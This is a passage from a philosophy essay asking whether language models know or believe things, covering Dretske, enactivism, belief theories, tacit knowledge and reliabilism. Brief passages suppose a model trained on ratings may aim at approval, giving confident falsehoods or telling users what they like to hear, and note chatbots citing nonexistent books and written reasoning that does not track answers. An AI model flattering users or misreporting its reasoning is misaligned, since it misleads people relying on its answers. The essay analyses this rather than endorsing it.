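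However, versatility comes in degrees, and it is hard to say how much of it a knower needs. A thermostat that learned its owner's habits and adjusted the blinds would be more versatile than an ordinary one, but many people would still hesitate to say that it knew how warm the room was. They may think it lacks a stake in the matter, because nothing good or bad happens to it when the room is cold, whereas a worm that goes the wrong way may starve.

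### Goals of one's own

Fred Dretske wanted to allow that frogs and dogs know things, but he denied that the computers of his day did. He argued this in a 1985 lecture, "Machines and the Mental", and in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), where he held that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them. A pocket calculator's owner reads its signals as numbers, but that meaning has no relevance for the calculator, which would process the signals in exactly the same way if the owner took them to stand for musical notes.

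In a 1988 passage that Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, Dretske also says that a system's successes have something like meaning only if the system can get things wrong. A faulty thermometer does not meet this condition, since its reading is wrong only because people want it to show the temperature. The thermometer itself is just responding to the heat and to its own fault. For the error to belong to the system, the system must somehow have the function of getting the temperature right, apart from what people want from it.

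Dretske held that an internal state gets its function from the system's history. Slater's *Naturalizing Semantics*, a study of his views and Jerry Fodor's, calls this a "genetic" account of information-processing functions. For example, a rat that learns which arm of a maze contains food develops an internal state that controls where it runs. The state has this control because it carried information about the food. Slater argues that the account fails to get from natural relations of this kind to intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something.

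If the account succeeds, language models may qualify as knowers. A calculator's makers decided how it would work, but nobody wrote the rules by which a chatbot answers questions about Japan. If some internal state leads it to print "Okayama", the state is probably there because it made predictions more accurate during training.

Cappelen and Dever maintain that ChatGPT can have aims and goals, and that one of its aims is truth. One could argue for this from its training history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts that did so helped earlier animals survive, even though nobody designed the heart. If natural selection can produce functions, perhaps training can too, and a model whose training rewarded true answers might have truth as an aim. It does not seem to matter that people set up the training for their own reasons, since collies have their own wish to herd sheep even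 though shepherds bred them to do it.

One difficulty is telling which aim the training produced. A model first learns to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes and fiction. It then learns to give answers that raters prefer, and raters may prefer a confident falsehood to an unwelcome truth. Such a model might aim at truth, at likely text or at approval, and in the Koraku-en case any of these aims would produce the answer "Okayama".

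Another difficulty is that having a function is much less than having a goal. A heart has a function but no desires or knowledge, whereas a collie has needs and feelings. Training gives a model aims at least in the sense that a heart has a function, but anyone who thinks knowers need goals will require more than that.

Knowers may not need goals. A person with severe depression may want nothing for a time and still know that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama. Defenders of the requirement can reply that this person had goals when learning the fact, or could have them again. But then the requirement is about what kind of creature can know things, and it doesn't explain what goals contribute to knowing where the garden is.

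### Bodies, lives and consciousness

Noë and Thompson are known for their work on enactivism, the view that minds arise from the activity of living creatures in their surroundings. Enactivism supports their position better than the comparison with maps does. A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs food to stay alive, so finding sugar is good for it regardless of what anyone thinks. If it swims towards something it cannot digest, it goes wrong by its own standard. A map that places Koraku-en in Kyoto misleads tourists, but the error does not harm the map, which has no standard of its own. Enactivists can thus explain how an error could belong to a system, which is what Dretske was looking for.

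Most of what people know has no bearing on their survival. A tour guide who was wrong about the year a feudal lord died would live just as long. Enactivists can reply that their theory explains how a creature comes to have a point of view, and that a creature with a point of view can also know useless facts. This may be true of every knower so far but not of every possible one. If life matters because living things can fare well or badly, a robot that had to find its own electricity might meet the requirement without being alive.

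Hubert Dreyfus asked in *What Computers Can't Do* whether intelligent behaviour needs a body that no digital computer can simulate. If it does, artificial intelligence cannot succeed. He discussed Descartes's view that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and so could not handle every situation as human reason can. Language models are evidence against this view, since a single set of weights can handle legal letters, recipes and questions about gardens.

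Some knowledge may require a body. Someone who has never walked on gravel may not know how it feels underfoot. But people who have never been to Japan can learn from books that Koraku-en is in Okayama, and their bodies play no obvious part beyond letting them read. An enactivist would say that they understand the books only because they have lived in places and moved around them. This claim is hard to test on humans because they all have bodies.

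Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, hold that knowledge belongs to human agents and that we attribute it to animals and machines only by metaphor or analogy. They consider it a category mistake to say that a language model has human-like knowledge, and they propose the term "knowledgeS" for what such models produce, where the S stands for "simulated".

Krzanowski and Lipińska accept that some animals have beliefs, and that reliabilism allows for animal and machine knowledge. If a dog believes that its owner is at the door, is right, and believes it because of its good hearing, it is hard to see why saying that the dog knows this would be only a metaphor. Krzanowski and Lipińska deny that machines have beliefs because they think machines have no mental states, but whether machines have mental states is one of the points in dispute.

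Consciousness is another possible condition. A person can know a fact without being conscious of it at the time, as the guide knows where Koraku-en is even in dreamless sleep. But some philosophers, including John Searle, have held that a state is mental only if it could become conscious. If they are right, and if knowing is a mental state, as Williamson holds, a system that could never be conscious could not know anything.

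*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, provided we understand these states in undemanding terms. Further evidence could defeat this reason, and the paper urges greater caution about attributing consciousness. Treating knowledge and consciousness separately seems sensible. Biologists study what bees know about where flowers are without first settling whether bees are conscious, and there is no accepted test for consciousness in machines.

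### What tool-using agents change

In their 2024 letter, Goddu and colleagues added that language models do not really do anything. That claim was easier to believe of a chatbot that only returned text. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly connected models to other programs and let them act over many steps. When a user asks such an agent to repair software, it can read the files, change a line, run a test, and use the error message to decide what to change next.

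The traffic-light argument is weaker when applied to models that act as agents. The person watching the lights on the wall cannot affect them, and a model learning to predict existing text is in a similar position. But an agent that changes a program and then sees a test fail receives information about the effects of its own action. Developers also train models on such tasks by trial and error, reinforcing whatever led to a working program. This resembles what psychologists call instrumental learning in rats, so the objection to Yildirim and Paul's term is now somewhat weaker. Models no longer learn only by prediction, though this does not show that an agent has the idea of causation.

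Tool use does much less to show that an agent has purposes of its own. The user still sets the task. The agent may add steps that nobody specified, such as installing a missing program, but usually as a means to completing that task. If it mistakenly books a train to Kyoto for someone who wants to see Koraku-en, the traveller, not the agent, ends up in the wrong city. Acting on the world is not enough to make something a knower, since thermostats do it too. Enactivists can therefore accept that agents act and still deny that they know anything, on the ground that nothing is at stake for them.

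### Which thing would be the knower

Even if an artificial system can know things, the "it" in "it knows where Koraku-en is" could refer to the model's weights, one running conversation, the character that the chatbot presents, or the whole system with its search tool and memory.

The weights are the most stable of these. Many conversations use the same weights at once, and the weights remain after the conversations end. If training has left in them whatever leads to the answer "Okayama", they are a little like the sleeping guide, who would give the answer if someone woke her. But until a program runs them, the weights are only numbers on a disk, and they seem more like a record than a knower.

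A running conversation is active, and it can contain information that the weights lack. If a user mentions that she is visiting the garden on Friday, the chatbot can use this later in the same conversation, but not in another conversation with the same weights. A drawback of treating conversations as knowers is that opening a chat window would create a new knower each time.

Most users who say that a chatbot knows something are probably thinking of the character, the helpful assistant who says "I". But a chatbot can play other characters. If a user asks it to play a medieval Norwegian farmer, the farmer may say that he has never heard of Koraku-en, and the chatbot will correctly say what it is once the game ends. Similarly, an actor who knows a city well can play someone who is lost in it. The farmer's ignorance is fictional, and a sceptic could say that the assistant's knowledge is fictional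 too. However, people rely on the assistant's answers about real places and don't treat them as part of a story.

These candidates can differ in what they know when a fact comes from the web. Suppose a model would answer "Kyoto" from its weights alone. With a search tool, it finds the ministry's text about the garden and answers "Okayama". Searching leaves the weights unchanged, so they still do not contain the correct location. The conversation contains it as long as the page remains in the model's input. The whole system may keep it longer if it saves a note for later conversations.

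The whole system probably did not know where the garden was before it searched. A tourist who looks up the garden on her phone learns where it is when she reads the answer. If being able to look something up were enough for knowing it, almost anyone with a phone would know a huge number of facts they had never read.

Saved notes are a harder case. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. They argued that Otto believes a museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, because he relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory. If a chatbot relies on its saved notes in the same way, a note about Koraku-en might count as part of what the system knows, even though its weights alone would produce "Kyoto".

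## Whether a language model has beliefs

Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street. Anyone who accepts this can easily add that he knows it, provided that the museum is there and he copied the address from a good source. With a chatbot, it is already disputed whether it has beliefs. On the justified-true-belief analysis, on reliabilism and on Sosa's account, a chatbot knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama only if it believes that it is.

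### Knowing without believing

The standard counterexample to the view that knowledge requires belief is Colin Radford's quiz contestant Albert. He gives the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing, because he has forgotten learning the date, though he still remembers it. If remembering a date is a way of knowing it, Albert knows when Elizabeth died, although he has no confidence in his answer.

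Many people share Radford's intuition. In 2013, Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel gave volunteers a story about a student who loses her nerve in an exam and writes down the right date as if guessing. They were much more willing to say that she knew the date than that she believed it.

Some philosophers reply that Albert has a tacit belief about the date. The evidence for this belief is that he gives the right date when asked, but a chatbot does that too. Anyone who credits Albert with a belief on this ground has to explain why the chatbot does not have one. Other philosophers reply that Albert does not know the date. They can still hold that knowledge requires belief, which implies that a machine without beliefs has no knowledge.

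If Radford is right, a sceptic cannot show that a chatbot knows nothing merely by showing that it has no beliefs. Albert, however, presumably believed the date when he first learned it, and he has many other beliefs about queens and years that allow him to understand the question. His case suggests that a believer's knowledge can outlast a particular belief, but it does not show that something that has never believed anything could know a date.

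Chatbots also differ from Albert in tone. He hesitates over answers that he has good reason to trust, whereas they have often given wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that none of the three usual ways of measuring a model's confidence is reliable. A user can ask the model how sure it is, but its reply is more text, which the program generates partly at random. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers gives a result that depends on settings the user can change. The model's probabilities can also be examined, but they concern tokens, not propositions. It may give "Okayama" a low probability as the next word only because its reply is more likely to begin with "The", as in "The garden is in Okayama".

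### Interpretationism

Most philosophers keep the belief requirement, so it matters what a model would need in order to meet it. Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, look only at how well beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer, whose opponent can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger, without knowing anything about its circuits. Davidson stressed that an interpreter must begin by assuming that a speaker is right about most obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise the interpreter could not work out what the speaker's words mean.

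On this view, beliefs and desires require each other. If a traveller wants to see the Koraku-en garden and boards a train to Okayama, we can infer that she believes it is there. If we don't know what she wants, we can infer very little about her beliefs from the same journey. So a model has beliefs only if its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of goals.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider one reason to doubt that it does, which is that a model only produces text, and this may be too narrow a range of action. They answer that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires, and that models can behave strategically in text. In a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 played a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the proposer, it tended to ask for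 less when it took the other role. Agents that repair software provide stronger evidence, since it is natural to explain an edit by saying that the agent believed the fault was in the file it changed.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that these agents get their goals from users, may start each session with no memory of the last, and respond to a mixture of training and instructions that may not form a single set of desires. Getting their goals from users seems to matter little to whether they have beliefs, since an employee who carries out someone else's plan still has beliefs about how to do it.

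They take the other reason, instability, more seriously. Small changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. If a chatbot told polite users that Koraku-en is in Okayama and rude users that it is in Kyoto, neither belief would explain all its answers. One could say that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. But if a chatbot aims to please, its answers are mainly evidence of what users like to hear, and we would need another way to find out where it believes the garden is.

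Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to a model without looking inside it, which critics regard as a fault. L.A. Paul has objected that interpretationism is too coarse, and her distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge suggests what it might miss. Suppose one system answers the question about balancing a ball on a box by using a world model, and another by comparing how often certain words occur together. If their behaviour never differs, an interpretationist has to credit them with the same belief. In practice it probably would differ, as GPT-4's answers did when the question was about a sphere and a cube, so an interpretationist could often tell the systems apart by asking more questions. The objection is strongest in the case of an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table, since no question would reveal how it works.

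### Cappelen and Dever's argument from observation

Cappelen and Dever also start from behaviour, but they do not begin with a theory of belief. Going by Millière and Buckner's summary, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who use ChatGPT can observe that it answers questions, just as they observe that other people do.
2. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions that make the answer a sensible thing to give.
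3. Beliefs and intentions come in networks, so anything that has a few of them has many.
4. So ChatGPT has a full set of mental states.

On this argument, a user who sees the chatbot answer "Okayama" already has good reason to think it has beliefs, without examining its activations. Cappelen and Dever even argue that research on the internal workings of language models cannot help us discover their mental states.

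The argument depends on what "answer" means. A calculator can give the answer to 12 × 12 without having intentions. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this sense, the first premise is true and the second is false. If answering means what a guide does when a visitor asks the way, the second premise is plausible, but a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT do it. Cappelen and Dever reply that such descriptions of ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence. They may be right about how people talk, but sincere and literal reports can be wrong, as when people reported for centuries that they saw the sun move round the earth. The argument therefore gives us an initial reason to attribute beliefs to ChatGPT, but we might have to give up that reason after learning more about ChatGPT.

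### Dispositional accounts

On the simplest dispositional account, to believe that p is to be disposed to behave as if p were true. Schwitzgebel defends a broader version, in which each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that we expect of anyone who has it, and people have the belief to the extent that they fit the stereotype. Someone who believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama will say so when asked, go to Okayama if they want to see it, infer that it is not in Kyoto, and feel surprised to read that it is in Kyoto.

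A chatbot fits part of this stereotype. It gives the right city, plans a trip to the right place and corrects a user who mentions Kyoto. Whether it feels surprise depends on whether it is conscious, which nobody has established. Schwitzgebel's account allows for in-between cases. If someone sincerely says that men and women are equally intelligent but regularly treats women as less intelligent, Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right either to say or to deny that this person believes in equality. A chatbot might be in between for a different reason, since it has the verbal dispositions but perhaps none of the feelings. If so, and if knowledge requires belief, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it knows where the garden is.

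Researchers can discover many of a chatbot's dispositions by asking it questions in varied circumstances, without understanding how its weights produce them. Feelings are the exception, because they are hard to detect from behavior and nobody knows how to look for them in the model's internal states.

### Representationalism

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that belief depends directly on a system's inner workings. For them, a model believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama only if some internal state represents this and plays the right causal role in what the model does. Until someone finds out whether such a state exists, even a perfect record of correct answers doesn't settle whether the model has the belief.

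Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations. They draw five conditions for representation from rival theories. A representation must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from a process that selected it for its role. They conclude that models satisfy all five, based on experiments in which researchers read or altered models' activations. Some of the clearest results come from small networks that learned a board game or a kind of arithmetic, and these results do not by themselves show that a commercial chatbot represents the location of a particular garden.

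Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that the models have beliefs. They say that even for a representationalist, beliefs have to guide action alongside desires, and they are unsure whether a model's representations do this consistently enough from one prompt to the next. They think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers can inspect every number inside a model, whereas its behaviour is more limited than a person's.

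Grace Helton has proposed a further requirement, that believers must be able to change a belief when there is strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that although a language model's weights are fixed after training, it still responds to evidence within a conversation. If a chatbot places Koraku-en in Kyoto and the user pastes in the ministry's text, it may well correct itself, but it will say "Kyoto" again in the next conversation. They compare this to forgetting, and suggest that a model's activations could be beliefs even if its weights are not. The comparison seems fair, since a person with severe amnesia who needs the same correction every morning still has beliefs.

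### Four conditions for a belief-like state

If beliefs are internal states, researchers need a way to recognise them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. They have in mind a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that helps determine what the model writes.

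| Condition | A state that meets it | A state that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It marks "Koraku-en is in Okayama" and most other well-known facts as true. | It marks about half of such facts as false. |
| Coherence | It marks "Koraku-en is in Okayama" as true and "Koraku-en is not in Okayama" as false. | It marks both sentences as true. |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for sentences about gardens, numbers and animals. | A high value means "true" for sentences about gardens and "false" for sentences about numbers. |
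| Use | When researchers switch it from true to false, the model stops answering "Okayama". | Researchers can read it, but switching it changes none of the model's answers. |

Each condition is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect a state to meet any of them perfectly, since people are not perfectly coherent either. They require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed so often. They apply this requirement only to settled questions that a model has had every chance to get right. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. Coherence also covers combinations of sentences. If the state works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should work for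 the two joined by "and", in either order.

None of the conditions is enough by itself. A state that tracked what most Westerners accept would be accurate about well-known facts and could also be largely coherent. The same two philosophers had earlier tested other researchers' methods for reading a model's beliefs, and found that methods that worked on plain sentences failed on sentences containing "not".

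Herrmann and Levinstein's standard requires a state that plays the role of belief in the model and that researchers can also measure and interpret. An opaque system could therefore have a state that does everything a belief does and still fail the standard because nobody can decode that state. Requiring states to be decodable is sensible for a research programme on measuring beliefs, but it would be too strict as an account of believing, because people had beliefs long before anyone could scan a brain. A human brain may also store beliefs about places and beliefs about numbers in different ways, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require internal representations of truth. So a model that fails uniformity may still have beliefs, but researchers will find it harder to tell what they are.

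### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have something less demanding than belief, which the philosopher Martin Davies called "tacit knowledge" in 1990. It falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it answers by looking up a stored statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France". It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. A program that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A system with tacit knowledge of a rule has no stored statement of it, but a single internal cause underlies the whole pattern of outputs that the rule describes.

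Suppose that a network completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might have one mechanism for all sentences about the location of the Eiffel Tower and another for the Brandenburg Gate. The two networks could give identical answers. But altering the Eiffel Tower mechanism would change every answer that depends on it, while altering a memorised sentence would change only one answer. Only the network with the shared mechanisms has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is.

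Davies set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity.** The same internal cause must handle all the inputs that belong to a pattern of meaning.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must share an internal feature that brings this cause into play.

Davies thought that the neural networks he discussed failed the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no feature that both inputs share. Budding replies that a model meets the condition if it represents similar inputs by similar lists of numbers and processes them in similar ways, even if the features are not identical.

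Budding attributes the similarity in how a model represents differently worded sentences about the same fact mainly to the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of numbers. But as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, this list contains no information about the words around the token, so later layers must produce much of the similarity. This correction changes where in the model the similarity arises, but Budding's argument can still hold. Her main evidence that a model's answers have shared causes is an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then did so in response to other wordings too. She calls this evidence preliminary.

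It is doubtful whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. Budding sets that dispute aside, though she accepts that it is a limited form of knowledge, according to *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article in Cursor, her university's news site. The editing experiment suggests a stronger reason for doubt. After the edit, a single internal cause leads the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so it meets Davies's conditions about as well as before. Yet nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because it isn't there. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense can be false, which makes it more like belief.

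Gareth Evans argued that tacit knowledge of grammar differs from belief because people can use a belief in many kinds of projects, but use their tacit knowledge of grammar only to speak and understand a language. If the same internal state helps a chatbot answer a question about Koraku-en, plan a trip there and correct a user's mistake, it is closer to a belief than to tacit knowledge of grammar. Those who say that Albert tacitly believes Elizabeth died in 1603 could have this kind of state in mind.

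### The platypus test

Llama-3's answers about platypuses show how much depends on the amount of coherence that belief requires. The strict definition that Fierro and colleagues applied comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who identifies knowledge with true belief but holds that no belief stands in isolation. They turn this into three conditions. A model believes p only if:

1. it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives;
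2. it believes everything that follows from p;
3. it believes nothing that implies that p is false.

Llama-3 assigned high confidence to the claim that platypuses are mammals. It also answered that they have hair or fur, which follows from that claim. But it answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore violated the third condition, so on this definition it did not believe that platypuses are mammals and could not know it.

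The contradiction disappears if "mammals do not lay eggs" is only a claim about mammals in general. When Fierro and colleagues prompted Llama-3 to explain its answer step by step, its output included the explanation that platypuses are mammals even though they lack some of the usual features, so its answer seems to have allowed for exceptions. It would have been fairer to ask whether all mammals, without exception, give birth to live young.

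The definition would be too demanding even if the contradiction had been real. Every logical truth follows from any statement, so under the second condition, a zoologist who has never considered some long, complicated logical truth does not believe that platypuses are mammals.

The third condition is a problem for anyone who admits to being fallible. An author might believe every sentence in her book about mammals but also believe, from experience, that at least one of them is false. One of her sentences is that platypuses are mammals. If all her other sentences are true and at least one sentence is false, the one about platypuses must be false. Her other beliefs thus imply that platypuses are not mammals, just as Llama-3's other answers did. The same reasoning applies to every sentence, so by this condition she knows nothing that she wrote. Most of us are in her position, because we believe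 that some of our opinions are wrong without knowing which.

Some coherence seems necessary for belief. If a pupil says that platypuses are mammals but denies that they are animals, have hair or produce milk, we would conclude that she is only repeating a sentence. The looser, predictive definition in the same paper requires only that a model probably gets the relevant consequences right. That is closer to how we judge people, but it does not specify which consequences are relevant or how many mistakes are too many.

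### Different answers to the same question

A model's errors sometimes depend on the wording of a question rather than its subject. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but names Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a related problem they named the "reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33% of the reverse questions, which gave the parent's name and asked for the famous child. Models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the difficulty seems to lie in retrieving what they learned in training. Similarly, someone who has learned French vocabulary only from French to English may struggle to translate in the other direction.

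Millière and Buckner (2026) observe that models that solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on slight variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Most of the studies they cite on this point appeared in 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates probably do not apply to the newest systems.

How much such results matter depends on the theory of belief. Suppose a chatbot is asked where the garden Koraku-en is, in a hundred different wordings, and answers Okayama to ninety of them. An interpretationist will probably still say that it believes the garden is there, since attributing that belief predicts most of what it does. On Schwitzgebel's account, the chatbot fits most of the stereotype for that belief. A representationalist will want to know why the other ten wordings failed. The chatbot may have an internal state that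 represents the garden's location but isn't activated by some wordings, or it may have memorised ninety separate answers.

### Saying one thing and doing another

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that chatbots have knowledge in a pragmatic sense, much as a text contains knowledge, because their answers are so often correct. But he argues that they do not use this knowledge as a basis for their own conversation. For example, a chatbot might explain why nobody should present an invention as a fact and then cite a book that does not exist. Broersen thinks that this disconnect differs from ordinary human lapses and is the source of chatbots' false statements. He also thinks that more data and training will not fix it, because the core training method cannot connect the knowledge to the behaviour.

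He argues from how models are trained and offers no measurements. Such arguments are risky because a process can produce abilities it does not directly select for. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution favours reproduction, not truth, yet humans track the truth about many things. Software agents also count against the claim that no amount of training could make the connection. When an agent reports a fault in a file, edits that file and reruns the test, it appears to be acting on its own report.

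Models that write out their reasoning before they answer provide better evidence of a gap. Millière and Buckner cite research from 2025 in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with the correctness of the answer, and some models did better after training on steps that made no sense. If a model's answer does not depend on its written steps, those steps are poor evidence of what it believes.

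The problem would arise more directly if a software agent told a user that Koraku-en is in Okayama and then booked her a train to Kyoto to see it. If a human travel agent did this, we would assume that he knew where the garden was and had made a slip, and we could ask him. The software agent might apologise and book the right train, but this would not tell us whether it had made a slip or whether one internal state had produced the answer and another the booking.

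## Reliability, luck and whose ability earns the credit

Suppose a chatbot does believe that Koraku-en is in Okayama. Whether this true belief is knowledge or a lucky guess depends on how the chatbot acquired it and whether anything supports it.

### Whether a model has any evidence

Some sceptics think that nothing could support a language model's beliefs. Cappelen and Dever, who disagree, set out the argument roughly as follows:

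1. Language models have no senses and no other way to gather evidence about the world.
2. Without evidence, their beliefs cannot be justified.
3. Without justification, they know nothing.

Krzanowski and Lipińska also conclude that models lack justification, and they object to two substitutes that researchers have proposed. A model can write out the steps that led to an answer, but they argue that these steps do not show that the answer is correct. Researchers can compare a model's claims with published sources, but then they have to trust the sources, and the checking has to stop somewhere. This second objection is too strong, because it would also deny justification to a person who looks up Okayama in an atlas, since that person also stops checking at some point.

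Cappelen and Dever reply that models do have evidence. Sometimes the evidence is easy to identify. If a user tells ChatGPT the colour of her car and later asks what colour it is, ChatGPT's evidence is what she told it. But ChatGPT can also name the capital of Mongolia when nobody in the conversation has mentioned it. Cappelen and Dever don't think ChatGPT was told this in its training text, because a model in training does not yet understand English. That seems right about the beginning of training, but less clearly right about the end, when the model can already use the language well.

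Cappelen and Dever suggest that the model's evidence is its own disposition to continue a text one way rather than another. They compare this with a speaker's sense of grammar. Most English speakers can tell at once that a string of words is ungrammatical, even if they cannot state the rule it breaks. Speakers acquire this sense through long exposure to English, and how a sentence strikes them is evidence of whether it is grammatical. Cappelen and Dever ask why a model's dispositions, which also come from long exposure to text, could not be evidence of what the capital of Mongolia is. They allow that this may be evidence only in an extended sense of the word.

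A sentence is grammatical partly because speakers of the language accept it, but a chatbot's disposition to write that there is a garden in Okayama does nothing to make that true, which weakens the comparison. Cappelen and Dever's rough account of how models form beliefs raises another problem. In that account, ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it. If this inclination is also its evidence, it has evidence for everything it believes, including its false beliefs, and having evidence would not distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess.

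They could reply that the inclination is good evidence only on subjects where it usually leads to true statements. But then it is the success rate that makes the inclination good evidence. According to reliabilism, the success rate can do this alone, and the sceptic's second premise is false.

### Goldman's reliabilism

Alvin Goldman's 1979 defence of reliabilism aimed to explain what makes a belief justified without using words such as "evidence" or "reasonable", which already contain the idea of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that he started from the idea that a belief's justification depends on what caused it. If Ingrid believes a neighbourhood is dangerous because she saw a black cat, rather than because of her evidence, her belief is unjustified.

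Goldman observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process can produce some false beliefs, but well over half must be true, though Goldman gave no exact figure. Since even good reasoning will produce falsehoods if it starts from them, he added that a belief reached by reasoning is justified if the starting beliefs were justified and reasoning of that kind usually leads from truths to other truths.

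On this view, the chatbot is justified in believing that Koraku-en is in Okayama if the process that led it from question to answer usually produces true beliefs. It doesn't need eyes, and it doesn't need to know that it is reliable, which is one reason internalists reject the theory. Many users probably think about chatbots this way already. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people in general implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning.

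It is less clear when the process behind the chatbot's answer begins. It might begin when the user presses "send", or it might include months of training. Lyons notes in *Algorithm and Parameters* that reliabilists disagree about how far back in time a process extends, and about whether a person must have acquired it in a reliable way. Suppose developers train a model only on fantasy novels, and by an extraordinary coincidence it answers questions about Japanese gardens correctly. Its beliefs about gardens are justified if the process begins with the question, since the model is then reliable, but not if the process includes the training, since training on fantasy novels hardly ever produces true beliefs about Japan. Real chatbots learn about famous gardens from mostly accurate texts, so for them both starting points will usually lead to the same verdict.

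### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman who looks out of the window, sees a maple tree, and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain that produced this belief happened only once, so they cannot be reliable, because reliability is a tendency to get things right over many occasions. Reliabilists must therefore assess the reliability of a type of process. But those events belong to many types, such as seeing, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and forming a belief indoors, and these types have different success rates. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory doesn't imply anything about whether she is justified.

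The same problem arises for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 98% of questions about famous places, 70% of questions about gardens, and 85% of all questions. "Where is Koraku-en?" belongs to all three groups. If a belief is justified only when the process behind it is right at least 90% of the time, the chatbot's belief about where Koraku-en is counts as justified if we use the first figure, but not if we use either of the others.

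If we use the 98% figure because the chatbot obviously seems to know where Koraku-en is, we are choosing the figure to fit the verdict, so the figure cannot explain why the verdict is correct. Conee and Feldman require a rule that selects the type in a principled way, gives plausible verdicts, and does not implicitly rely on how good the believer's evidence is. They think the prospects of finding one are "worse than bleak".

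In 2004, James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for choosing the right type among beliefs that come from the same information-processing procedure. With a rule of this kind, we could divide questions about gardens by the garden's fame, its country and the wording of the question, and stop when further divisions no longer change the success rate. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that Beebe's rule either fails to select a single type or makes "reliable" mean no more than "true". The second problem arises if we keep dividing until only one question about Koraku-en is left. A chatbot that always answers "Okayama" then has a success rate of 100%, however it arrives at that answer.

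Conee and Feldman give an example of why this is a bad result. Jones believes for no good reason that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elms have that number of notches, so he is right whenever he does this calculation with such a leaf. Yet he doesn't know that the tree is an elm. Reliabilism was supposed to explain why, but it can do so only if we assess a broader type of process, such as classifying things by magic numbers.

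Olsson has suggested using the types that ordinary people would name. If we asked people how the woman came to believe there was a maple outside, most would say that she saw it, and few would mention the weather. In experiments by Martin Jönsson, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions largely agreed on which verbs to use. This probably wouldn't help with chatbots. Some people might say that the chatbot remembered where the garden is, some that it looked it up, and some that it guessed. These words describe different mechanisms, and the people using them usually don't know which one the chatbot has.

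Justification does seem to depend on the mechanism. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one chatbot has a mechanism for retrieving the locations of well-known places that is right 98% of the time. Another has learned nothing about Koraku-en in particular, and answers questions about Japanese gardens by naming a city with a well-known castle, which is right 30% of the time. When asked where Koraku-en is, both chatbots answer "Okayama". A reliabilist should say that the first is justified and the second is not, even though we could describe both as answering a question about a famous place.

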